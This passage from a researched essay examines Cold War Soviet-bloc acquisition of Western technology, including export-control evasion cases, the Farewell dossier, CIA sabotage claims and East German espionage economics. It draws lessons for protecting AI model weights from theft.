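The white paper's 70 percent figure covers only the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant, and it includes classified documents as well as goods under export control. The National Academies later gave it as the share of everything acquired that was subject to export controls, which doesn't fit the white paper's other numbers. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, and companies or governments restricted only 10 to 20 percent of those, so roughly three-quarters of all the documents were open to anyone. The white paper's narrower figure suggests that Western governments were controlling the right things but failing to keep them from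 the Soviet bloc.

Two-thirds of the collectors' requirements went unmet each year, which the Pentagon took as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security had some effect. That seems right, although the collectors kept trying for the items they had missed, so they probably obtained more than a third eventually. The number of requirements also grew by about 15 percent a year.

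The programme seems to have cost more than it saved in research spending. Soviet ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, while the VPK's purchasing fund, at half a billion rubles a year, would have totalled about 2.5 billion over the same period. The comparison is rough, since the VPK may not have spent the whole fund and the reported savings covered only some of the acquisitions. The ministries presumably valued the programme more for better designs and shorter development times than for the money it saved.

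### Buying production lines in quantity

The VPK usually wanted one item to study or copy. A second programme bought production and test equipment in quantity for Soviet factories to use immediately. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services jointly ran this programme, apparently through the ministry's Main Engineering and Technical Administration. Intelligence officers largely staffed and managed the department, which grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983.

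Computers and chipmaking equipment made up nearly half of the diversions that Western governments detected. In a single year in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces, three chip testers and 10 mask aligners, which position the patterns for a chip's circuits. Over about ten years it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of which was not under Western export controls. Trading companies also shipped finished chips to the bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

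The evidence for this second programme is weaker than for the VPK's. American analysts reconstructed it from shipments they had detected and other intelligence, and they had no Soviet reports showing how many orders it filled. It was probably much larger than the VPK's programme in monetary terms.

Some orders belonged to both programmes. The electronics ministry wanted the Xincom tester both as a sample to copy and in quantity for its production lines. But the two programmes posed different problems for the West, and AI presents the same two problems. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only one copy, just as the VPK often needed only one sample. A country short of compute needs thousands of chips, and buying that many involves suppliers, shippers and banks, any of whom might notice.

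The white paper also disagreed with the Bucy report's relaxed view of product sales. By 1985 the Pentagon considered protecting dual-use products just as important as protecting the know-how behind them. Most of the VPK's requests for "technology" were for hardware alone. The quantity purchases did support Bucy's concern about keystone equipment, which made up much of what the Soviet Union bought.

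### Open publications, exchanges and legal purchases

Soviet collectors could get a great deal legally. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, documents from NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source for Soviet aerospace engineers, who used them in building a space shuttle very similar to the American one. Collectors searched commercial databases and ordered reports from the US government's technical information service. The VPK picked out at least 35 scientific conferences as sources. Soviet officials considered some of the conference material among the most useful they had and credited it with saving about 100 person-years of research.

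Academic exchanges worried American officials more. Casey complained that the United States sent young people to study Pushkin's poetry, while the Soviet Union sent middle-aged specialists to the professors who worked on sensitive technology. Lara Baker, a computer scientist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a student at MIT or Stanford could start a course with a blank notebook and finish a year later with a microprocessor of his own design. The Bucy task force had thought this kind of active teaching was the most effective at passing on know-how. Soviet students faced stricter restrictions than East Europeans, who could take much the same courses.

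The VPK's results suggest that exchanges and other open collection produced a lot of material of modest value. The Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which did most of this work, accounted for about 20 percent of the requirements that were fully met but only about 5 percent of the most valued acquisitions. The number of American universities on the VPK's lists rose from about 20 to more than 60, but the Pentagon had little evidence that particular visiting scientists were working on the VPK's orders. The white paper suggested keeping sensitive government documents out of public databases, but noted that this might hold back American research too.

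The bloc also bought whatever it could openly. The Kama River truck plant contained more than $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make chips. When Western governments restricted the sales, it turned to smugglers. A legal contract could also cover for spying. Soviet customers sent "acceptance engineers" to Western factories, often for a year or more, to check the quality of their orders, and some of them stole production data.

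By the late 1980s, Soviet buyers could get some goods from countries outside CoCom that made them independently. Taiwanese and South Korean companies, for example, sold personal computers that contained no controlled American parts. CoCom's members could pressure those countries' governments but had no authority over what companies there made and sold.

### Illegal sales and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

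In an illegal sale, the manufacturer or its agent knows that a controlled item is going to a forbidden country. Such sellers usually applied for a licence but lied about what the machine could do or who would use it. The best-known example involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer.

As King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, which took the order to Toshiba Machine. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across, moving its cutting tools along nine axes at once. CoCom banned sales of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba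 Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model to a civilian electricity plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for the two-axis model. Two of the machines were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. Four smaller five-axis machines, sold for $10.7 million and disguised as drilling machines, were running there by late 1984.

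Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and then told CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, or 12 percent of its exports. C. Itoh, the trading house that had brokered the deal, could not sell machine tools to those countries for three months. Police arrested several employees, and senior executives resigned from Toshiba Machine and its parent. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. In 1988 Congress passed a law that would bar companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

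It is uncertain whether the milling machines made Soviet submarines quieter, despite the scale of the scandal. The National Academies stated that the new propellers had substantially reduced America's ability to track Soviet submarines and warships, but cited no evidence. King's College London treats the claim as an allegation, as it does the widely repeated figure that the submarines became twenty times quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range to be much use.

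The timing offers some support. A Russian specialist in submarine noise, quoted on the message board of IUSSCAA, an association of veterans of the US Navy's underwater listening network, wrote that Soviet factories became about ten times more accurate in making propellers during the 1980s. But he said the same of gears and shafts, which a propeller mill doesn't make. The Soviet navy had also begun to get quieter submarines before the machines arrived, with the Victor III class entering service in the late 1970s. The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* reports that some naval circles credited that improvement to John Walker, a US Navy man who spied for the Soviet Union for nearly two decades, though that link is also an assumption. The VPK had separately been collecting equipment for quieting submarines, including an instrument for analysing sound. The milling machines probably did help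 the Soviet Union make accurate propellers in quantity, but the public evidence does not show that they caused the quieter submarines.

### Diversion and the Bruchhausen and VAX cases

In a diversion, a buyer who is permitted to have an item passes it on to someone who isn't. The manufacturer often knew nothing about it. By 1985 American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in this trade. Many of them worked for diverters, independent traders who took orders for a fee or a commission. A diverter would agree a contract in Moscow, often receive payment through a Western bank, and arrange the purchase, front companies and shipping himself. Soviet officials had little contact with him in the West and ran almost no legal risk.

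Werner Bruchhausen, a West German, was one of the most successful suppliers of controlled technology to the Soviet bloc. In October 1974 he set up four companies at the same address in southern California, and later added eight more. Anatoli Maluta, a Russian-born American, ran them with Sabina Tittel. The subcommittee investigator Fred Asselin (1982), whose summary appears in *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, found that between 1977 and 1980 the companies bought more than $10.5 million worth of electronic equipment and sent over 300 shipments abroad, none with a proper licence. Most went to West Germany, then through Switzerland or Austria to the Soviet bloc. Because the exports from the United States were themselves illegal, the case involved smuggling as well as diversion.

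According to the appeals judge Canby (1992), in *United States of America v. Werner Bruchhausen*, Bruchhausen's agents assured manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States. They made out two invoices for each shipment, and the one for customs showed a tenth of the real value. They exported computers and military communications equipment as "electrical" goods or "meters". Hans-Jürgen Koenig, one of Bruchhausen's associates in West Germany, told investigators that orders for Bulgaria carried the code 7200. He also said that the group had set aside $150,000 for Maluta's legal fees in case of arrest, and that Maluta had embezzled about $800,000 from the group.

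Baker, who examined the shipping papers for the prosecution, concluded that the Soviet Union had bought at least one complete chip factory through the network. The orders covered everything from saws for cutting silicon crystals to equipment for packaging the finished chips. Soviet buyers usually ordered four of each item, and Baker thought two were for production and two for spare parts. He also noticed that they asked for exact model numbers and showed no interest in outdated production equipment.

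The US government could have stopped the network sooner. The American consulate in Düsseldorf received two anonymous letters about it in 1977 and 1978, and two manufacturers later reported suspicions. The Commerce Department had only about eight investigators at headquarters and three in New York to cover the whole country. One of its agents interviewed Maluta, who said he knew nothing about export controls and would cancel the suspicious order. Nobody looked much further until early 1980. The invoices Baker saw were from 1978 and 1979 for production equipment and from 1979 and 1980 for test equipment, so much of the factory probably left the United States after the first warnings.

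After Commerce Department agent Robert Rice had gathered enough evidence, the Customs Service put about 15 agents on the case. They replaced the contents of one shipment to Moscow with sand. Customs paid for the crates and air freight because Commerce refused to.

A court convicted Maluta and Tittel. Bruchhausen stayed in Europe until May 1985, when British police arrested him, and Britain then extradited him. In May 1987 a judge in California sentenced him to 15 years in prison and a $15,000 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Five years later the appeals court threw out the conviction. Prosecutors had charged him with wire fraud, which requires cheating someone out of property. The manufacturers had received the full price, and Canby held that they had no property right in where their products went afterwards. He did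 not question that the exports had taken place, and he added that Bruchhausen might still be punishable under other laws.

Richard Mueller, another West German, worked on a larger scale. He had more than 75 firms in six countries at one time, and between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. Late in 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, which Soviet engineers could have used to design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on the way, but Mueller escaped. He was still wanted in West Germany and the United States when the white paper appeared in 1985.

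### Espionage and the routes that mattered by 1990

The Soviet bloc used espionage to get military secrets it could not buy openly. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981 and gave it information on advanced American radars and missiles. The Pentagon estimated that he had saved the Soviet Union tens of millions of rubles and about five years of work. Another American, James Harper, sold the Poles dozens of documents on missile defence. He got them through his girlfriend, later his wife, who had access to them at a defence contractor. In West Germany, Manfred Rotsch passed on information about the Tornado combat aircraft for years while he headed a planning department at one of the companies that built it. Export controls could not have prevented any of these cases because they apply to commercial sales.

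KGB and GRU officers also collected unclassified papers, attended conferences and dealt with diverters, so the intelligence services' 90 percent share of the most valued acquisitions does not mean that spies stole nearly all of them. The figure covers only the VPK's programme, so it also leaves out most of the production equipment that the Soviet Union bought in quantity.

The National Academies found that by 1990 diversion and legal purchases in third countries, meaning those outside both CoCom and the communist bloc, had come to account for most successful acquisitions. More of the technology the Soviet Union needed was dual-use, and more countries made it, so buying it was often easier and cheaper than spying. The Soviet Union was also losing the help of the East European intelligence services as their governments fell. The Academies' panel had seen classified evidence but published no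 count of acquisitions by route, so outsiders cannot check how large the shift was.

The panel also found that diversion had continued through 1990 despite American pressure on third countries to stop it. Many of these countries' governments had too little money and expertise to enforce controls, and some did not see the Soviet Union as much of a threat. The penalties were too small to deter traders who could make large profits.

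## What Western counterintelligence found and stopped

The investigators who broke up smuggling networks like Bruchhausen's worked on one case at a time. Western governments had little evidence until 1981 that these cases were part of a single planned effort, although the Soviet leadership had reorganised its technical intelligence in 1970. They found out because a KGB officer offered the records to France.

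### Why American intelligence missed the programme

Intelligence agencies mostly work from "requirements", lists of what their governments want to know. Weiss, who handled technology policy on the National Security Council staff, recalled that in the early 1970s no American requirement covered scientific espionage or the loss of technology, and that few sources, if any, reported on either. When he and some colleagues asked for help, officials told them there was no evidence of a grand design, no requirement and no source. Officials set no requirement because they had no evidence, but they lacked evidence partly because nobody had the job of looking for it.

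Several incidents suggested a coordinated Soviet effort to acquire American technology, but none proved it. About a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the factory floor. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to visit nearly every American computer and chip firm as well. The request was legal and came too late for the Defense Department to object.

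*Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a history published by an association of former intelligence officers, describes how Weiss gathered about 30 scientists, technologists and intelligence analysts into an informal group he called the American Tradecraft Society. It also cites a later estimate that by 1975 the KGB's Directorate T had at least 77 agents and 42 trusted contacts inside American companies and laboratories. Officials were entitled to doubt a theory built on anecdotes, but they were wrong to treat the lack of reports as evidence against it.

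The situation improved somewhat under President Carter, who asked for details after the CIA began reporting that Western computers were reaching Soviet defence plants. The CIA assigned staff to the subject. Carter also ordered the first comprehensive government study of technology transfer, but it barely dealt with secret collection.

### Vladimir Vetrov and the Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer and KGB officer who collected technology in Paris from 1965 to 1970. Near the end of his posting he crashed his car while drunk, and Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF, helped him hide the accident from his superiors. Prévost also worked with the DST, the French domestic counterintelligence service. Back in Moscow, Vetrov got a job evaluating what Line X officers sent home from all over the world.

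In 1980 Vetrov contacted Prévost and offered to spy for the DST. The DST had little experience of running agents abroad, but Vetrov believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. He handed over his first documents in Moscow in March 1981, according to *Farewell* (2021), an article from AASSDN, a French association for the history of the country's secret services. His first contact was a French businessman. Later he exchanged shopping baskets in a market with the wife of a French military attaché. He never asked for money, and his motives seem to have been frustration with the Soviet system and perhaps a grudge over his career.

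The DST gave him the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the documents then went to the CIA. Weiss counted 4,000 documents, while Oleson gives 4,000 pages, which would be much less material. Weiss wrote that the documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and contained over 100 leads to people they had recruited. Oleson puts the number of officers at 250 in one place and repeats Weiss's figure in another.

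Vetrov's spying lasted less than a year. In February 1982 he missed a meeting in Moscow. He had stabbed a KGB colleague to death and wounded a woman he was having an affair with, apparently because he thought the colleague had come to arrest him. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for the attack. An incautious letter to his wife then led the KGB to question him about espionage, and Soviet authorities executed him in January 1983.

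### New agencies and mass expulsions

Washington quickly made technology loss a priority and assigned people to look for the thefts that Weiss had struggled to interest anyone in. The CIA created a Technology Transfer Intelligence Center, and the Pentagon set up groups to assess the damage and tighten controls. In 1981, the interagency Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee took charge of collecting and analysing intelligence for export control decisions. The National Academies found that the committee gave officials information about particular cases and control lists but made no licensing decisions.

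CIA director William Casey sent his deputy to brief NATO governments about Line X. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials. Weiss wrote that the briefings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Oleson gives a higher total, saying that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the next year and that the KGB hurriedly withdrew 200 more.

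Public records can't confirm Oleson's number. The US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987) lists 135 publicly announced expulsions in 1983, 82 of them in Europe, and 19 in 1984. Excluding the 47 from France leaves 107 for the two years. Many of those had nothing to do with technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), which gives a slightly higher State Department total for 1983, counts 18 Soviet diplomats expelled from Bangladesh and 18 from Iran. Bangladesh had accused its 18 of interfering in politics and funding opposition groups. Governments often kept expulsions quiet, so the true totals were higher, but nobody has published a list showing that they included 150 Line X officers.

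Vetrov's information also exposed agents whom Western security services had missed for years. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who passed on information about the Ariane rocket, had worked for the KGB for a decade. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union for about 20 years.

### Altered products for Soviet collectors

The Farewell documents listed what Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed a more aggressive plan to Casey: American intelligence would supply some of these items itself, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later.

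He thought the plan would work even if a double agent revealed it, because Soviet officials would then doubt everything else Line X had collected and might reject good technology along with bad. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved it. Casey kept the plan from Congress and from White House officials who favoured détente, because he feared they would block or leak it.

The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI ran the programme with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. Oleson repeats a story that the president of Texas Instruments let Soviet buyers in Rotterdam intercept a chip tester that had been modified to work properly for a few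 months and then malfunction.

At least one of Weiss's examples is doubtful. He wrote that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design, but it resembled the shuttle that NASA flew, and its designers were using NASA documents years before the deception began.

Weiss's clever argument about exposure left out the risk to Vetrov, who was still free and supplying documents when Weiss met Casey. If the KGB had found that someone was altering exactly the items on its list, it would have had good reason to search for the leaker. Vetrov's arrest a few weeks later, for unrelated reasons, removed that risk.

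The argument also depends on how hard the goods are to check. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the Soviet side thoroughly checked its secret purchases (*KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*). Even successful checks would have taken time and skilled labour, as Weiss intended. But a buyer who could test goods easily would lose little by learning that some were fakes. Someone who steals a weight file can start testing it as soon as it runs, but might miss a flaw that appears only in rare situations.

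Weiss said that the Soviet Union never detected the programme, but Oleson says that Soviet officials eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology. He also says that two American traitors, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, gave the KGB partial information about the programme. Some of Oleson's account comes from a YouTube documentary. The programme probably existed much as Weiss described it, but almost everything known about its effects comes from participants or from writers who relied on them.

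### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous story about the programme comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff. Reed wrote that the KGB tried to steal control software for a Siberian gas pipeline from a Canadian supplier, and that American intelligence altered the software first. In his account, the software ran normally for a while, then changed the pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure burst the pipe. He wrote that this caused the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space, and that the Air Force's intelligence chief put it at three kilotons, about a fifth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

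Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called the story "rubbish". He told The Moscow Times that Reed must have meant an accident near Tobolsk that April. Builders had laid a pipe through marshland without the bend it needed to cope with temperature changes or the weights to hold it down. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose out of the swamp. When the night turned cold it shrank and snapped, and a spark set fire to the gas and to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt. The city of Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day while workers replaced the damaged sections. The pipes didn't supply Western Europe, and Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

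A former KGB chief had reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But other evidence also counts against Reed:

- Weiss's own article, published eight years before the memoir, mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no altered software and no explosion.
- The dates don't fit well. Reagan approved the sabotage plan in January 1982, as The Moscow Times reported in *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, and Reed said that the software ran normally for four or five months. An explosion in April would have come too soon. Other versions put it in the summer or at the end of October.
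- The political scientist Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no media reports from 1982 that confirmed the explosion, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years.
- Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, a group that campaigns to declassify records, retold Reed's story but had found no government documents about the explosion.

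Secrecy could explain the missing documents. Reed said nobody had kept written records of the discussions about how to use Vetrov's material. It is harder to explain how a three-kiloton blast on a major pipeline could leave no other public trace. Reed may have combined a real sabotage programme with a real accident. The story is unproven and probably wrong in its main details, so it is poor evidence of what the deception achieved.

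### Whether Soviet collection recovered

Weiss claimed that the expulsions caused Line X to collapse in Europe and that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". He was judging his own work, since he had warned about the problem for a decade, proposed the deception and received an award at the White House for it. He also wrote that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, at least double the one-third a year that the Pentagon reported for the whole VPK programme.

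By contrast, a National Academies panel reported in 1991 that it could not identify any overall change in the late 1980s in Soviet bloc efforts to acquire Western technology for military use. It added that collection seemed to have "continued unabated" during the five-year plan that began in 1985.

Weiss wrote mainly about Line X, while the panel considered every collector and route, including military intelligence, the East European services and the diverters. Expelling diplomats did little to stop a trader like Richard Mueller, who tried to send VAX computers to the Soviet Union several months after France acted. In July 1986 American officials uncovered another shipment of computers and related equipment, worth tens of millions of dollars and apparently bound for the Soviet Union. According to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report,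 the goods had travelled through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria.

The KGB also kept seeking Western technology. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a KGB officer working under cover at the United Nations in New York. He had paid an informant thousands of dollars for information on robotics, computers and artificial intelligence, but the informant was secretly helping the FBI. Italy, Sweden and Switzerland also expelled Soviet officials for industrial or scientific espionage that summer.

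So Weiss was probably right that Line X suffered badly in Europe for a time, but wrong that Soviet collection as a whole never recovered. The panel's evidence was also limited, because it had no later source comparable to Vetrov, who had supplied the ministries' own accounts of what they received. The panel could see that the Soviet Union was still trying to get technology, but it had much less information about how often those attempts succeeded.

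### What a lack of reported thefts can show

Vetrov chose to reveal the programme. Without him, Western governments might have gone on treating the cases they uncovered as isolated crimes. The National Academies warned in 1987 that the few known cases of espionage and diversion were probably a limited, and perhaps unrepresentative, guide to the total. They had no doubt that many diversions escaped detection.

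A simple calculation shows how easily a large programme can stay hidden. Suppose it has the same chance of discovery every year, whatever happened in earlier years. If that chance is 10 percent, the programme has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 31 percent chance (0.9¹¹) of staying hidden for eleven, the time from the Soviet reorganisation in 1970 to Vetrov's disclosures. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates for the Soviet Union or for AI companies.

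| Assumed chance of discovery each year | Chance of staying hidden for 3 years | Chance of staying hidden for 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 57 percent |
| 10 percent | 73 percent | 31 percent |
| 20 percent | 51 percent | 9 percent |

In reality the chance would change from year to year. It was presumably lower in the early 1970s, when no American agency had orders to look, than after 1981.

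The same arithmetic applies to the theft of AI model weights. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival state is stealing a company's weights, and that any such operation has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year. After three years without a discovery, the observer should still put the chance of theft at 42 percent, so the lack of a discovery is only weak evidence of security. Reported thefts are also fewer than discovered ones, because a company may keep a theft secret. Known insider cases at AI companies, like the diversions that customs officers caught, include only what someone noticed.

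This doesn't mean that undiscovered thefts have taken place. Weiss complained that officials forgot that "having no evidence does not mean it is not true", but the same argument would support any suspicion, including a false one. A company can infer more from a lack of detected thefts if it would probably have noticed one. It can test how likely that is by hiring people to try to steal its weights and counting how often its staff catch them. If staff would catch 80 percent of real thefts within a year, a year with no detected theft would reduce the observer's estimate from 50 percent to 17 percent. A foreign intelligence service may be harder to catch than the hired testers, though, so the company should treat the catch rate from its tests as an upper limit.

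## What the Soviet bloc could do with what it acquired

Even an undetected theft does little harm if the thief can't use what he took, and Soviet bloc countries often struggled to use the Western technology they acquired. They had to get a sample, understand it, find the tools and materials to make it, produce it reliably, and spread it through industry. They were much better at the early stages than the later ones.

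### Copying IBM's computers and Intel's chip

The Soviet Union modelled its Ryad series of large computers on the IBM 360 and 370. It copied their architecture, the set of instructions a program can give the machine, so a Ryad could run software written for IBM's customers. But this meant Soviet designers had to keep following IBM. The white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense lists a mid-1970s request from the radio ministry for manuals for three models of the 370, along with data from 1974 or later on IBM's operating system. By 1985 the Pentagon thought that Soviet industry could maintain adequate military technology by itself but depended on the West for new ideas.

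East German engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. The historian Kristie Macrakis found that by 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was making only 80 to 100 computers a year (cited in Glitz and Meyersson, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, 2017).

Soviet engineers also copied chips well enough for military use. Their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A that kept the American number in its name, and many Soviet military systems used it. Most Soviet chips were based on Western designs, and direct copies of a Texas Instruments family had been improving Soviet weapons since the mid-1970s.

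The Pentagon expected copying to work less well as chips grew more complex. To copy a newer chip, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and master the processing steps that produced them. Engineers can see from a finished chip where each part goes but not how to make it, and the Bucy report recommended protecting this kind of know-how. The white paper described Soviet basic research as sound, but design, testing and production engineering as weak.

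*Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, by the US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton, reports that by 1986 the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one. The agency mostly blamed Soviet production and management, and thought export controls were only "possibly" a cause. Bulk purchases of chipmaking machines had narrowed the gap but not closed it.

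Stolen documents saved research time. Soviet officials estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them about five years in developing their own. Soviet forces got better weapons as a result, but the Pentagon found that the basic time needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same.

### Unused photocopiers and contested computers

New equipment often failed to spread even when it worked. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a survey years later, in 1975, found many of them unused. In 85 percent of Soviet design offices, staff still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Merton also cites the economist Morris Bornstein, who concluded in 1985 that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly because industry struggled to absorb it. The CIA had written in 1969 that the Soviet system delayed and weakened the effect of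 even imported factories and licences.

Soviet organizations competed with one another for other equipment. Galeev and Sastry, drawing on Soviet archives, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries often outbid one another and asked several intelligence services for the same machine. This competition raised the price and made the shortage worse, although a central plan should in theory have sent scarce computers where they mattered most. The examples don't show how common such competition was.

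### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany put unusual effort into microelectronics. By the late 1970s its leaders hoped that computers would revive an ageing industry, and decided that covert acquisition was the best way to get the technology. On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi, the East German security ministry, for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. During 1988 Stasi sources delivered a sample and information on how to manufacture it. The Stasi recorded the request as "partly" fulfilled.

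East Germany then built a prototype but had trouble mass-producing it. When the East Germans unveiled the chip, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked when they would start making it in quantity, and his embarrassed hosts hurried him away. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin 2008) tells this story as part of a sceptical account of Stasi technology spying. East German factories struggled to build rooms clean enough for chipmaking, and the shortages typical of a planned economy kept interrupting production.

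East Germany had the same trouble with a simpler chip, even with expert help. In 1985 the Japanese company Toshiba agreed to supply equipment and know-how for 256-kilobit memory chips for 25 million West German marks, and it provided enthusiastic customer service. After the 1987 scandal over milling machines, Toshiba offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the designs. They destroyed copies and kept the originals. Yet each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54. The government subsidised the chips so heavily that East German factories paid only 17 marks for each.

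East Germany was also late to mass-produce 16-bit microprocessors, starting about four and a half years after West Germany and seven and a half years after their introduction in the United States. It could not make a 32-bit processor until 1989, when it did so using information stolen from Intel. Altogether it spent 14 billion West German marks on microelectronics.

Officials also had reasons to hide how badly things were going. In July 1985 an East German trade delegation negotiated to buy 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which was willing to print an East German maker's name on them. The chips cost about half as much as domestic ones, but one delegate admitted that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo", the ruling party's leadership. In 1981, when the Stasi's economic staff reported that the Politburo's policies were ruining industry, the minister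 had the report destroyed and made its authors apologise.

### Measuring what the Stasi's information was worth

The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson produced the best measurement of what espionage did for an economy, using a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, each with its date, source and keywords. The number arriving each year fell during the 1970s, then rose to a peak of 15,658 in 1988. Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

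The economists matched keywords to 16 industrial sectors and compared the flow of information with productivity in each sector from 1970 to 1989. By productivity they meant total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the 2017 working paper, which sets out the method in detail, their main equation is:

Change in ln(A_W/A_E) = ρ(S/Y) + η(patent gap) − θ ln(A_W/A_E) + sector effect + year effect

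A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity in a sector. S is the number of items the Stasi received about that sector over three years, and Y is the sector's East German output in millions of euros. The patent gap compares the two countries' patent applications relative to output, as a rough measure of their own research. The left side covers the following three years, to give factories time to use the information. A negative ρ means espionage helped East Germany catch up.

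The sector effects remove lasting differences between industries, and the year effects remove shocks common to all of them. The estimate therefore depends on whether a sector caught up faster than usual after the Stasi received more information about it than usual. The preferred estimate of ρ was −0.049, so an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information (1.4 items per million euros of output) reduced the log productivity gap by about 0.069 over three years.

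This pattern could make espionage look more useful than it was, because the Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore isolated changes in the flow of information that probably did not result from such targeting. One test used only informants who were already active in 1970 and held their spread across industries fixed. Another used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they retired or lost their jobs.

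| Test | Estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| Preferred version | −0.049 |
| Leaving out computers and electronics | −0.043 |
| Informants already active in 1970 | −0.066 |
| Informants who stopped reporting | −0.121 |
| Quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap | −0.388 |
| Quarter of cases with the largest productivity gap | −0.032, not clearly different from zero |
| Items the Stasi graded "very valuable" | −3.592 |

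Both tests gave larger effects than the preferred version. The test based on informants who stopped could overstate the effect if West German counterintelligence caught more spies in industries that were about to advance, but the economists found no sign of this. They also checked whether East German espionage appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany, which it should not have done. The combined results showed no clear effect, but the estimates for single countries were often too imprecise to rule one out, and the whole study covers only 16 sectors.

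A few items accounted for most of the benefit. The Stasi began grading its information in 1980 and rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". Each of these had about 70 times the effect of an average item. Items with middling grades, which made up most of the collection, had no detectable effect, though oddly, low-value items also seemed to help. The grades are an imperfect guide because 60 percent of items had none, and the economists who estimated these effects filled many of the gaps with the informant's usual grade.

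Espionage worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, probably because its engineers in those industries could understand and use what they received.

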